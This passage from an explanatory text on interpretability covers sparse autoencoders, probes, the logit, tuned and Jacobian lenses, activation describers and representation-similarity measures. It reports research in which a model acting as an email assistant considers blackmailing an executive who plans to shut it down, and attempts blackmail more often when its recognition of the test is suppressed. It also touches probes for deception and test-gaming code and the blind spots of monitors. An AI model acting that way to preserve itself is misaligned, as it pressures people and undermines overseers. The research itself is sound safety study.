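The first term is the reconstruction error, and λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. Without the factor ‖d_i‖, the autoencoder could lower the penalty by halving every f_i and doubling every d_i, without making the features any sparser. The penalty also pushes the activations of active features below their true strength. If a single feature has a direction of length 1 and a true strength of 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2.

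For the triangle, an autoencoder with the right three directions recovers feature 1 correctly when it is active alone. When features 1 and 2 are both active, it outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) and reconstructs the vector at half its length. If that pair is common and the autoencoder has room for a fourth feature, it can learn the direction d₁ + d₂, which reconstructs the pair exactly with one active feature. A learned feature can therefore be a frequent combination of the network's features rather than one of them.

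### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Early sparse autoencoders were trained on small networks. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token. Many features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Dead features made up 2 per cent of the smallest autoencoder and 65 per cent of the largest, leaving it with about 12 million working features.

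Training does not label the features, so researchers label each one by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. For feature 31164353 of the largest autoencoder, essentially all of these texts referred to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues report that the feature also activated more weakly on other bridges, monuments and nearby tourist attractions. It responded to pictures of the bridge too, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text.

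They then tested the label in two ways. First, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). It rated the strong activations as highly consistent with the label. The second test is an intervention. A researcher can set one feature's activation to a chosen value a by editing the residual stream:

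h′ = h + (a − f_i) d_i

This leaves the other features and the reconstruction error unchanged. Templeton and colleagues report that such edits steered the model in ways that matched the features' labels, including deception and sycophancy. They warn against reading too much into the existence of these features, since a model that represents lying does not necessarily lie.

The ratings measure only how often the bridge is present when the feature is active. A feature can do well on this measure and still be inactive in many cases where the bridge is present.

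### Splitting, absorption and what is left over

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied such gaps in *A is for Absorption* using an easily checked concept, the first letter of a word. In an autoencoder trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B, they found one feature for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". This is called *feature splitting*. A larger autoencoder may also replace one feature for mathematics with separate features for algebra and geometry. Splitting does little harm as long as researchers can find all the resulting features.

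*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. One feature appeared to detect words that start with "s", but it did not activate on "short", a word the model can spell. A separate feature for "short" activated instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a linear probe for initial "s", about a fifth of the main feature's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much along the probe's direction as the main feature does when active. Removing the "short" feature from the residual stream greatly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. When Chanin and colleagues first took out the feature's component along the probe's direction, removing the rest had no significant effect. The "short" feature therefore also supplied the information about the word's first letter.

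The sparsity rule explains why this happens. Suppose "starts with s" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1. Using both features on the word "short" gives a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing along their sum has length √2, so it reconstructs the word equally well with a penalty of only 1.41λ. The "starts with s" feature then has to switch off for "short", or its direction would be added twice. In a toy model with four features, Chanin and colleagues recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another.

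The researchers found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model autoencoders they tested. Changing an autoencoder's size or sparsity reduced absorption but didn't remove it. No single feature they selected recognised first letters as well as a linear probe did. This is a serious weakness for monitoring, because a feature that seems to detect deception may fail to activate on particular kinds of deception.

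Barez and colleagues also list instability across random seeds as a known fault. Retraining the same autoencoder from different starting weights produces a partly different set of features, so a feature from a single run may reflect that run more than the network. Keeping only the features that recur in several runs helps, but it would not exclude absorption, which should also recur because it lowers the loss.

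Finally, the reconstruction is incomplete. Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, and the missing part can contain the concept of interest. Tiwari and colleagues found this with a probe that detects code written only to pass the visible tests. The autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 26 per cent of the probe's signal. Removing the 50 most important features changed 32.7 per cent of the probe's predictions on the reconstructed vectors, but only 2.1 per cent on the original ones.

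### A comparison with labelled probes

If a sparse autoencoder splits activations into the concepts a model uses, its features should make good inputs for a probe, especially when labels are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page. They used Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

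Each autoencoder probe was a logistic regression fitted to the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines were logistic regression, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks fitted to the original activation vectors, as well as logistic regression on the principal components of those vectors.

With so many methods, some autoencoder probe will beat the baselines on some datasets by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore picked the method with the best validation score for each dataset, and tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the choices improved the test score. This doesn't work if the validation data are unlike the test data, so for wrong labels and changed inputs they compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression.

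| Condition | Range tested | Effect of using autoencoder probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | up to 1,024 examples | slightly worse |
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 | no average gain |
| Unequal classes | 5 to 95% positive | no average gain |
| Wrong labels | 0 to 50% flipped | no average gain |
| Changed inputs, such as another language | 8 datasets | often worse |

The poor results on changed inputs came partly from the features themselves. The probe for the phrase "living room" relied on a feature with an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, because the feature was not active on the French phrase. Templeton and colleagues found many multilingual features in Claude 3 Sonnet, so this limitation doesn't apply to every feature or every autoencoder.

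An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes. It used one dataset and combined information from all tokens, while Kantamneni and colleagues mostly used the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues combined tokens for the autoencoder probes alone, those probes beat the baselines on 19.6 per cent of 60 datasets. This fell to 8.7 per cent when they also gave the baselines a good way to combine tokens.

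The result is strong evidence against replacing ordinary probes with current autoencoders. It is weaker evidence against the autoencoders' features being real. As Kantamneni and colleagues point out, even a model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage, since logistic regression can already find a useful direction by itself.

### Concepts nobody thought to label

Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that such a comparison leaves out the method's main advantage, which is that it can find concepts nobody was looking for. Before training a probe, someone has to think of a concept and label examples. Engels and colleagues found the circles for weekdays and months using sparse autoencoders. There is also some evidence that the features match directions found by other means, since Saurez and colleagues report that autoencoders trained without class labels recover features that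 align with the directions of class names such as "France".

Kantamneni and colleagues accept part of this reply. An ordinary probe gives one direction for the whole task, while an autoencoder can break the task into several features that researchers can inspect separately. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one feature was active on many sentences that were labelled grammatical but looked wrong. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25 per cent of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature was much more accurate than logistic regression. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, another feature showed that the AI texts usually ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

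But logistic regression could also have led to both discoveries. It flagged many of the same mislabelled sentences, and when Kantamneni and colleagues ran the probe for AI text on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it was most active on punctuation. Autoencoders are mainly more convenient here, because public catalogues already list many features with their top examples and labels.

Those labels also need checking. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Once a feature has suggested a new concept, researchers can collect labelled examples and test it with an ordinary probe. The defenders' reply is therefore a good argument for using autoencoders to generate hypotheses, but it doesn't make a feature's failure to activate evidence that a concept is absent.

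### Which features carry a probe direction's effect

Researchers can also use a sparse autoencoder to split a probe's score into contributions from individual features. If the probe's weight vector is w, feature i contributes f_i(w·d_i), where f_i is its activation and d_i is its direction. The rest of the score comes from a constant and the reconstruction error. One way to explain the probe is to list the features with the largest |w·d_i|, whose directions are closest to the probe's. Tiwari and colleagues tested whether these are also the features that affect the model's behaviour.

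Researchers instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively, then asked it whether factual statements were true or false. Their probe direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Erasing it at layer 20 changed the model's answer on 18.1 per cent of statements, so the direction affects behaviour. They then ranked the 16,384 features of an autoencoder for that layer by closeness to the probe direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in each feature. The top 200 features in the two rankings had only 22 in common, though about 2 would be expected by chance.

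Next, they removed sets of 16 features and measured how often the answer changed. They also measured the relative change in the probe's score, which is 1 when the whole direction is erased.

| What they removed | Answers changed | Change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% | 1.00 |
| Features chosen by closeness and activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
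| Features closest to the probe direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features the answer is most sensitive to | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features closest to the direction are mostly not the ones that matter, because closeness ignores how active a feature is. A feature with w·d_i = 0.5 and an activation of 0.1 adds 0.05 to the probe's score, while one with w·d_i = 0.1 and an activation of 3 adds 0.3. Tiwari and colleagues took activation into account when selecting a set of 16 features. Only 3 of these were among the closest features, and the set changed almost three times as many answers as the closest features did.

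They also conclude that the features high in both rankings carry two thirds of the direction's effect, since 12.1 is about two thirds of 18.1. The last column makes this doubtful, because removing these features changed the probe's score by only 5 per cent. Most of their effect probably comes from the parts of their directions at right angles to the probe's. Chanin and colleagues' test on the word "short" could settle the question. If removing only the part of each feature along the probe direction left the answers unchanged, the features' effect would not come from that direction.

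The changed answers also weren't more honest. In a run of 800 statements, removing the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. These features push the model towards saying "True", whether or not the statement is true. The experiment tested one layer of one model with one autoencoder, and a different autoencoder could divide the same direction into different features.

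## Translating activations into words

A probe needs a concept that someone has already named, and a sparse autoencoder's features come without names. A language model uses its unembedding matrix, which has one row per token, to turn its last activation vector into words. Researchers can apply the same matrix to a vector from a middle layer and list the tokens with the highest scores.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

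This shortcut is the *logit lens*, named after the scores (logits) that the softmax function converts into probabilities:

softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream vector at layer ℓ, norm is the model's final rescaling step and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The final vector equals h_ℓ plus everything that later layers add, and the logit lens leaves out those additions. The approximation works fairly well near the end of the network, where few additions remain.

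The logit lens fails in early layers because a network can store a concept along one direction and later move it to the direction that the unembedding matrix maps to the right word. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, and the unembedding matrix's rows for "spider" and "table" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A middle layer represents a spider as (0, 1), and the later layers add twice the second coordinate to the first. The final vector is (2, 1), so "spider" gets a higher logit than "table". The logit lens applied to the middle layer gives "table".

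The *tuned lens* learns a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ for each layer and replaces h_ℓ with A_ℓh_ℓ + b_ℓ. Training makes the resulting prediction match the model's final one as closely as possible. This correction can undo a change of coordinates, but training also rewards any cue that helps predict the output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example in which the model has to identify Mars before it can answer "red". The tuned lens shows "red" from about 38 per cent of the way through the network and ranks "Mars" lower. The logit lens shows "Mars" only in later layers, and before 58 per cent depth it produces fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

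In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens predicts the output better than the logit lens almost entirely because of the bias term b_ℓ, which is the same for every input. Its better predictions there are therefore not evidence that it decodes anything from the activation vector.

### The Jacobian lens

The same paper, which a team at Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of partial derivatives. In this case, each entry records how much one number in the final vector changes when one number in the middle vector changes slightly. The lens uses an average of many Jacobians:

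J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], averaged over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts

The source position t is the token whose vector changes, and t′ is the same token or a later one, where the effect appears. The researchers averaged over source positions, later positions and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like the model's training data. This gives one square matrix per layer. The readout is

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓh_ℓ))

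If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. In the two-dimensional example, the Jacobian has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). It turns (0, 1) into (2, 1), so the readout is correctly "spider".

That example needs no averaging because the later layers do the same thing to every input, but in a real network the Jacobian varies with the prompt. In a question about legs, strengthening the representation of a spider makes "eight" more likely. Averaged over a thousand unrelated texts, such prompt-specific effects should largely cancel, leaving the representation's general tendency to make the model say "spider" at some point.

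In a commentary that Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda compares the J-lens with the tuned lens (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The tuned lens uses regression to make a best guess about the final vector, including whatever the later layers will compute. The J-lens instead uses a derivative, which gives the effect of a change in the activation that is too small to trigger much further computation.

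Nanda also explains why later positions matter. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" immediately, although the word is unlikely to come next and may be useful only several tokens later. He points out that in the paper's tests, versions of the lens restricted to the current token scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

Those tests used six kinds of prompt in which the model has to compute a known word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered these words best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step facts and associations, and larger for translation, poetry, misspelled words and the order of arithmetic operations. The tuned lens found almost nothing on the poetry and association prompts. At most depths, however, the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, as one would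 expect of a lens that reveals intermediate steps.

### From noise to the next token

The researchers mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and expressed layer depth on a scale from 0 to 100. The readouts are largely noise until a depth of about 38. From there to about 92, they often contain abstract concepts, and the same concept tends to stay near the top across neighbouring tokens. In the last few layers, the readouts switch to the next token.

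In one prompt, the model had to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the J-lens first gave "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven". In the final layers it gave "edly", the next piece of the word. The model output only the copied sentence.

For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the result of each step appeared in order in Claude Opus 4.5. The number 21 reached the top rank at a depth of about 71, 42 followed about eight points later, and 49 ranked first only in the final layers. Activation patching gave the same order. In experiments by Csordás and colleagues on Llama 3.1 70B, by contrast, later steps of a calculation did not depend on later layers. Both results may be correct, since the models, prompts and methods differ, but the order in Opus 4.5 may not hold for language models in general.

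The noise in the first third may arise because early layers contain little that the model could put into words, or because the average Jacobian is a poor approximation over so many layers. The researchers leave this open, but one experiment that doesn't rely on the lens suggests that the activations themselves change at a depth of about 38. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the activation's position between the two pure cases followed the proportions of the mixture. From about 38 onwards, it was usually close to one country or the other and switched sharply at a threshold.

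### Swapping one word for another

Each token has its own *J-lens vector*, which is its row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ. To replace one concept with another, the researchers put the two vectors v_s and v_t side by side in a matrix V and computed

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, c contains the activation's coordinates along the two vectors, and σ swaps these coordinates. If an activation has coordinates of 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", the edited activation has 0.5 for "spider" and 3 for "ant". The part of the activation at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

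Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. Replacing its internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" at every token changes the answer to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, replacing the unstated intermediate concept with a random alternative of the same kind produced the answer that fit the replacement in 54 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

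The swap could also work without a second step of reasoning if the vector for "spider" already contained some of the vector for "8". To test this, the researchers swapped the answers directly and compared the depths at which the two edits took effect. Swapping the intermediates took effect about 17 per cent earlier, which suggests the model uses the animal to find the number.

The next test was whether one edit would affect several uses of a concept. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes how replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. The full results, which cover sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, are more mixed. The answer matching the new word came first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the edit was twice as strong. The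 edit worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures occurred where the original word's J-lens vector was only weakly present, so the model may represent those concepts in a way that the lens doesn't capture.

### The J-space

The J-lens vectors outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream and can together span all of it, so any activation can be written as a combination of them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines the *J-space* more narrowly, as all the points that can be reached by adding together a small number k of J-lens vectors with non-negative weights. The paper usually sets k to at most 25.

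For example, suppose three J-lens vectors lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If k is 1, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin. If k is 2, each pair of vectors covers a third of the plane, so the J-space is the whole plane. The definition excludes much of the representation space only if k is small compared with the number of dimensions.

An activation's *J-space component* is the point in the J-space nearest to that activation, found approximately with a search algorithm. In the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active above chance. They account for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions would explain.

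To test how much this small component matters, the researchers built a different representation of each unspoken intermediate by averaging the activations over prompts that implied it and subtracting the average over all intermediates. The J-space component usually accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the resulting vector's variance. They then swapped different parts of these vectors on 90 two-step questions.

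| What they swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| J-space component | 61% |
| Everything outside the J-space | 28% |
| Everything outside, with J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

Most of the effect outside the J-space disappears when the intermediate can't re-enter the J-space in a later layer. J-lens vectors should have some influence on the output because of how they are constructed. But they were chosen for their tendency to produce their own words, and here changing the "spider" vector changes a number in the output.

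Other tasks use information without relying on its J-space representation. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the J-space representation of "Spanish" for that of "French". The model answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The results were similar for all eight passages they tested.

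They also returned to the line-breaking task, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had represented character counts on a curve. When Sonnet 4.5 continued the text, number words were almost absent from the J-lens readouts, and changing counts in the forties to counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the model was asked for the length of a line, number words appeared in the readouts, and the same edit changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model can therefore use a count without representing it in the J-space, and a monitor that reads only the J-lens would miss that count.

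### Suppressing the J-space

Next, at every token over a range of layers, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors by setting the activation's projection onto each to zero. They kept the vectors for words among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the edit wouldn't simply prevent the model from giving its answer.

Editing the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero. Multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage were almost unaffected. Summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an unedited Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on school mathematics fell much less when the model could write out its working, which fits the idea that written steps replace some of the intermediate results it would otherwise keep in its activations.

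This edit removes ten vectors per token, where about 25 are typically active, and leaves likely output words alone. Anthropic therefore overstates it by describing it as deleting the J-space entirely. A skill that survives the edit may still depend on the J-space.

In one test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the J-lens showed "leverage" and the beginning of "blackmail", as well as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed a list of words associated with tests and fiction, the share of runs in which the model stated that the situation was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

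Nanda is cautious about this result because removing the vector for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write "fake", and what it has written affects what it does next. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of recognising the test without saying so from the effect of writing it down. The model still declined to blackmail in 93 per cent of the edited runs, often giving ethical reasons.

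### The comparison with a global workspace

In global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, mostly without awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, where other processes can read it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* claims that the J-space has a similar function. The model can name the contents of the J-space, change them on instruction and use them in several kinds of reasoning, but routine text prediction mostly doesn't use them.

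Measurements of the weights also support the comparison. In the middle layers, feed-forward steps amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. Some attention heads are especially good at copying these vectors from one token to another. In one experiment, the researchers added the vector for a word, such as "lightning", and asked the model what thought they had injected. The model named the word in 54 per cent of trials, but in only 9 per cent when they switched off the 1 per cent of heads that copied best. Switching off the same number of random heads did not reduce the rate.

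The capacity of this workspace depends on what counts as one item. When the model read lists of unrelated words, the combined readouts from the middle layers contained only about six of the words read so far, and the readout from any single layer contained one or two. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared after the first few words, including those it had not yet read. The readout seems to represent the category "animals" through the words for its members, so 25 active vectors need not correspond to 25 separate ideas.

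Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the brain version of the theory, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. In the human brain, information enters the workspace through *ignition*, a sudden, self-amplifying jump in activity. They say the J-space has not yet been fully tested for ignition. The experiment with mixed country names, which the Anthropic team added after their first draft, shows a similar sharp transition. Dehaene and Naccache accept it as evidence of all-or-none representation, but say it is unclear whether the capacity limits resemble human ones.

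They also stress that the brain sustains its workspace through loops between regions, whereas a transformer processes each token in a single pass through its layers. Successive layers, and the tokens the model writes and then reads back, may partly replace these loops. The Anthropic team likewise does not claim that the model reproduces the theory's full architecture.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness and moral status in AI systems, raise a different objection in the same collection. In the original theory, the workspace broadcasts to separate modules. The Anthropic team did not show that the model has such modules, so it is less clear what "global broadcast" means in the model. Butlin and his colleagues regard the results as the strongest evidence of consciousness in language models that this kind of research has produced, but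 remain very uncertain whether the models have any subjective experience. The Anthropic team takes no position on that question. Nanda finds the evidence for a shared store of intermediate results persuasive without the workspace analogy.

### Limits of the lens and tests on open models

The J-lens can only name concepts that are a single token in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection", an attempt to manipulate a model through text it reads, appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection". "Photosynthesis" appears as the fragment "phot". The readout also lists concepts without showing how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to several statements. The researchers can't make sense of some readouts, and they haven't measured how often this happens.

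The *template lens* in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* addresses the problem of longer words. For each of about 12,700 words, the researchers collected passages that end just before the word would appear and averaged the model's activations there. The vector for word w is

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is the average for that word, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance of the activations. Apart from the small penalty λ, this is the linear discriminant from the earlier comparison of probes. It works about equally well for words of one to four tokens. Replacing "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" changed the stated nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But the template lens sometimes skips to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does, because it too relies on correlations rather than causal effects.

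Anthropic released code for the J-lens, and the website Neuronpedia offers a demonstration on open models. Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, had access to an advance draft and repeated several experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They used 25 prompts to compute the lens.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the word the model is about to name | weak positive effect |
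| Separate bands of layers | similar, but less distinct |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | moderate success |
| Translation and misspelled words | reproduced |
| Two-step factual questions | swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate |
| Poetry and arithmetic | not reproduced |

Nanda considers the core claims replicated. The result for two-step questions matters most, because the Claude experiments on intermediate reasoning depend on showing that the intermediate isn't just the answer in another form. Nanda suspects that the questions easy enough for Qwen involved pairs like France and Paris, whose vectors are closely related. The failures on poetry and arithmetic could be due to mistakes in the replication or to the weaker model. Until someone repeats these tests with better-matched questions, the evidence for multi-step reasoning through the J-space comes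 mainly from Anthropic's models.

Qwen's vocabulary contains single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean", and the replication also found these tokens in the readouts for ambiguous sentences, puns and lines of poetry. Pushing the activations away from these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. This result is preliminary, but it shows how much the lens depends on the vocabulary, since English has no single token for such a phrase.

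The method needs little enough compute that outside groups can use it. Each prompt takes one backward pass for every dimension of the residual stream, and in Anthropic's tests a lens computed from ten prompts outperformed the other two lenses. Nanda's group computed a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters from four prompts in about an hour on eight GPUs.

### Language models that describe activations

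A list of single words can't express a relation or answer a question. Several methods therefore give an activation vector to a language model and let it respond in sentences.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) requires no training. The researcher takes a vector from one run and inserts it in place of a token in a second prompt. That prompt might list a few names with short descriptions and end with a placeholder, which the vector replaces. If the vector encodes a person, the model may continue with a description of that person. The model was not trained to interpret vectors inserted this way, so the result can depend heavily on the prompt and the chosen layers.

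*LatentQA*, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced the same year, adds training. Each training example consists of activations, a question about them and the correct answer. The activations might come from a model instructed to talk like a pirate, and the question might be what style its reply will have. Fine-tuning teaches a second copy of the model to answer the question from the activations alone. *Activation oracles*, from a 2025 paper by Karvonen and colleagues, extend this training to a wider range of tasks, including classification questions and predicting the text around the token that an activation came from. The aim is an oracle that can answer questions it hasn't been trained on.

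A *natural-language autoencoder* trains two models together, without needing questions and answers. One model describes an activation in words, and the other rebuilds the activation from the description. Training them together can produce a private code, in which a false statement helps the second model rebuild the activation. The *oracle lens* in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reduces this risk by training the second model first and then freezing it. The first model proposes short phrases, the frozen model converts each phrase into a vector, and a weighted sum of these vectors has to approximate the activation.

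On a piece of faulty code, the oracle lens produced "delete keys while iterating", which identifies the bug. But the lens accounts for only 31 per cent of the variance in the activations on average (after they are rescaled to vary equally in all directions), and it requires fine-tuning two extra models. According to the paper, free-text methods generally require much more computation than the J-lens and are more likely to produce descriptions with no basis in the activations.

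Even a correct description may come from the describer's own knowledge. Activations often contain enough information to reconstruct much of the prompt. If a describer works out that the prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower, it can answer "Paris" even if the model under study had not represented the city. In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Millicent Li and colleagues found that a method can succeed on the usual benchmarks without any access to the activations. In controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected the describer's knowledge rather than the other model's. A useful baseline is therefore to give a language model the prompt alone and ask it the same questions.

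Describers can also omit concepts that are present in the activation. The oracle lens misses most of the variance, so its phrases may leave out some of these concepts. Like a failed probe, an omission is only weak evidence that a concept is absent.

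## Comparing the representation spaces of different networks

Comparing two networks is harder than examining one because their activation vectors have no common coordinates. Training starts from random weights and the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so the fifth neuron of one network does not correspond to the fifth neuron of another. The layers may also differ in width, with 768 numbers per vector in one and 4,096 in the other. Even at equal width, the axes can differ. Rotating all of a layer's activation vectors would change nearly every number, but if the next layer starts with weighted sums, different weights could undo the rotation.

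To compare two networks, a researcher runs the same n inputs through both and stores the activation vectors in two matrices, X and Y, with one row per input. Each row then represents the same photograph or sentence in both matrices, but the columns don't correspond. Every similarity measure ignores some differences between X and Y, and the result can depend on which differences it ignores.

### What counts as the same

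*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares two spaces using the distances between inputs within each. The researcher lists the distance between every pair of inputs in the first space, does the same in the second, and computes the rank correlation between the two lists. For example, one network might put "dog" and "wolf" at distance 1, "dog" and "truck" at 5, and "wolf" and "truck" at 5.5. If another network puts the same pairs at 2, 3 and 4, the order is the same and the two spaces get the maximum score of 1, even though the second network puts the truck relatively much closer to the animals.

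*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds one direction in each space so that the inputs' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair of directions, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average correlation, which is 1 whenever an invertible linear map turns one representation into the other. If the vectors have about as many dimensions as there are inputs, CCA finds high correlations even between unrelated representations, much as a linear probe can fit random labels. A variant called SVCCA therefore keeps only the top principal components of each space.

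*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the dot products between inputs. After subtracting the mean from each column of X and Y, the linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. This equals the cosine between the two networks' tables of dot products, with each table treated as one long vector.

Let X have two uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, scaled so that XᵀX is the identity matrix. If Y is a rotated copy of X, then XᵀY is the rotation matrix, whose squared entries sum to 2, and YᵀY is the identity, so CKA is 2/(√2 × √2) = 1. If Y is instead X with its first coordinate multiplied by 10, then XᵀY has 10 and 1 on its diagonal, and the numerator is 10² + 1² = 101. YᵀY has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, so the denominator is √2 × √10,001, or about 141.4, and CKA falls to 0.71.

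The stretch loses no information. A linear probe with weights w₁ and w₂ on the original makes the same predictions as one with weights w₁/10 and w₂ on the stretched version, provided there is no penalty on large weights. But CKA would also be 0.71 if Y contained only the first coordinate, so that score alone could reflect either a harmless change of scale or the loss of a coordinate.

*Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* ignores distances and asks only which inputs are close together. For each input i, the researcher finds its k nearest neighbours in both spaces, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and averages the share they have in common:

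overlap = (1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

For unrelated representations the expected value is k/(n − 1), whatever the width of the vectors.

| Measure | What has to match | Effect of stretching one axis |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | order of distances between inputs | usually lowers the score |
| CCA | positions along the best-matched directions | none |
| Linear CKA | dot products between inputs, up to a common factor | lowers it to 0.71 in the example |
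| Nearest-neighbour overlap | which inputs are closest | usually lowers the score |

Rotating the whole space or rescaling it evenly changes none of the four scores, provided RSA uses ordinary distances. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, warn that scores from different measures aren't directly comparable. The best measure depends on the question, so CCA suits checking whether linear probes would work equally well on both networks, while nearest neighbours matter more for a search engine.

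### Stitching two networks together

*Stitching* tests whether one network can use another's activations. The researcher joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of the other and trains a map between them, usually a matrix and a constant vector. If the combined network performs well, the two representations are compatible once the map is applied.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reviews several experiments that connect parts of different networks. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi stitched a network trained on photographs of objects to one trained on photographs of places, and the combined network still performed well. Early layers were more interchangeable than late ones. In 2022, Merullo and colleagues found that a single linear map from a vision model into a language model was enough for captioning images and answering questions about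 them. Moschella and colleagues connected networks without training a map. They used the similarities between inputs as a shared representation, which allowed an encoder trained on English to work with a decoder trained on French.

A trained map between two networks can learn part of the task itself, as a probe can, so good performance is more convincing if the same procedure fails when the first network is untrained.

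### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues propose that neural networks trained on different data, for different tasks, and even on different kinds of input are converging towards the same representation. They expect this to be a statistical model of the world that produced the data. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and texts correspond to the shadows.

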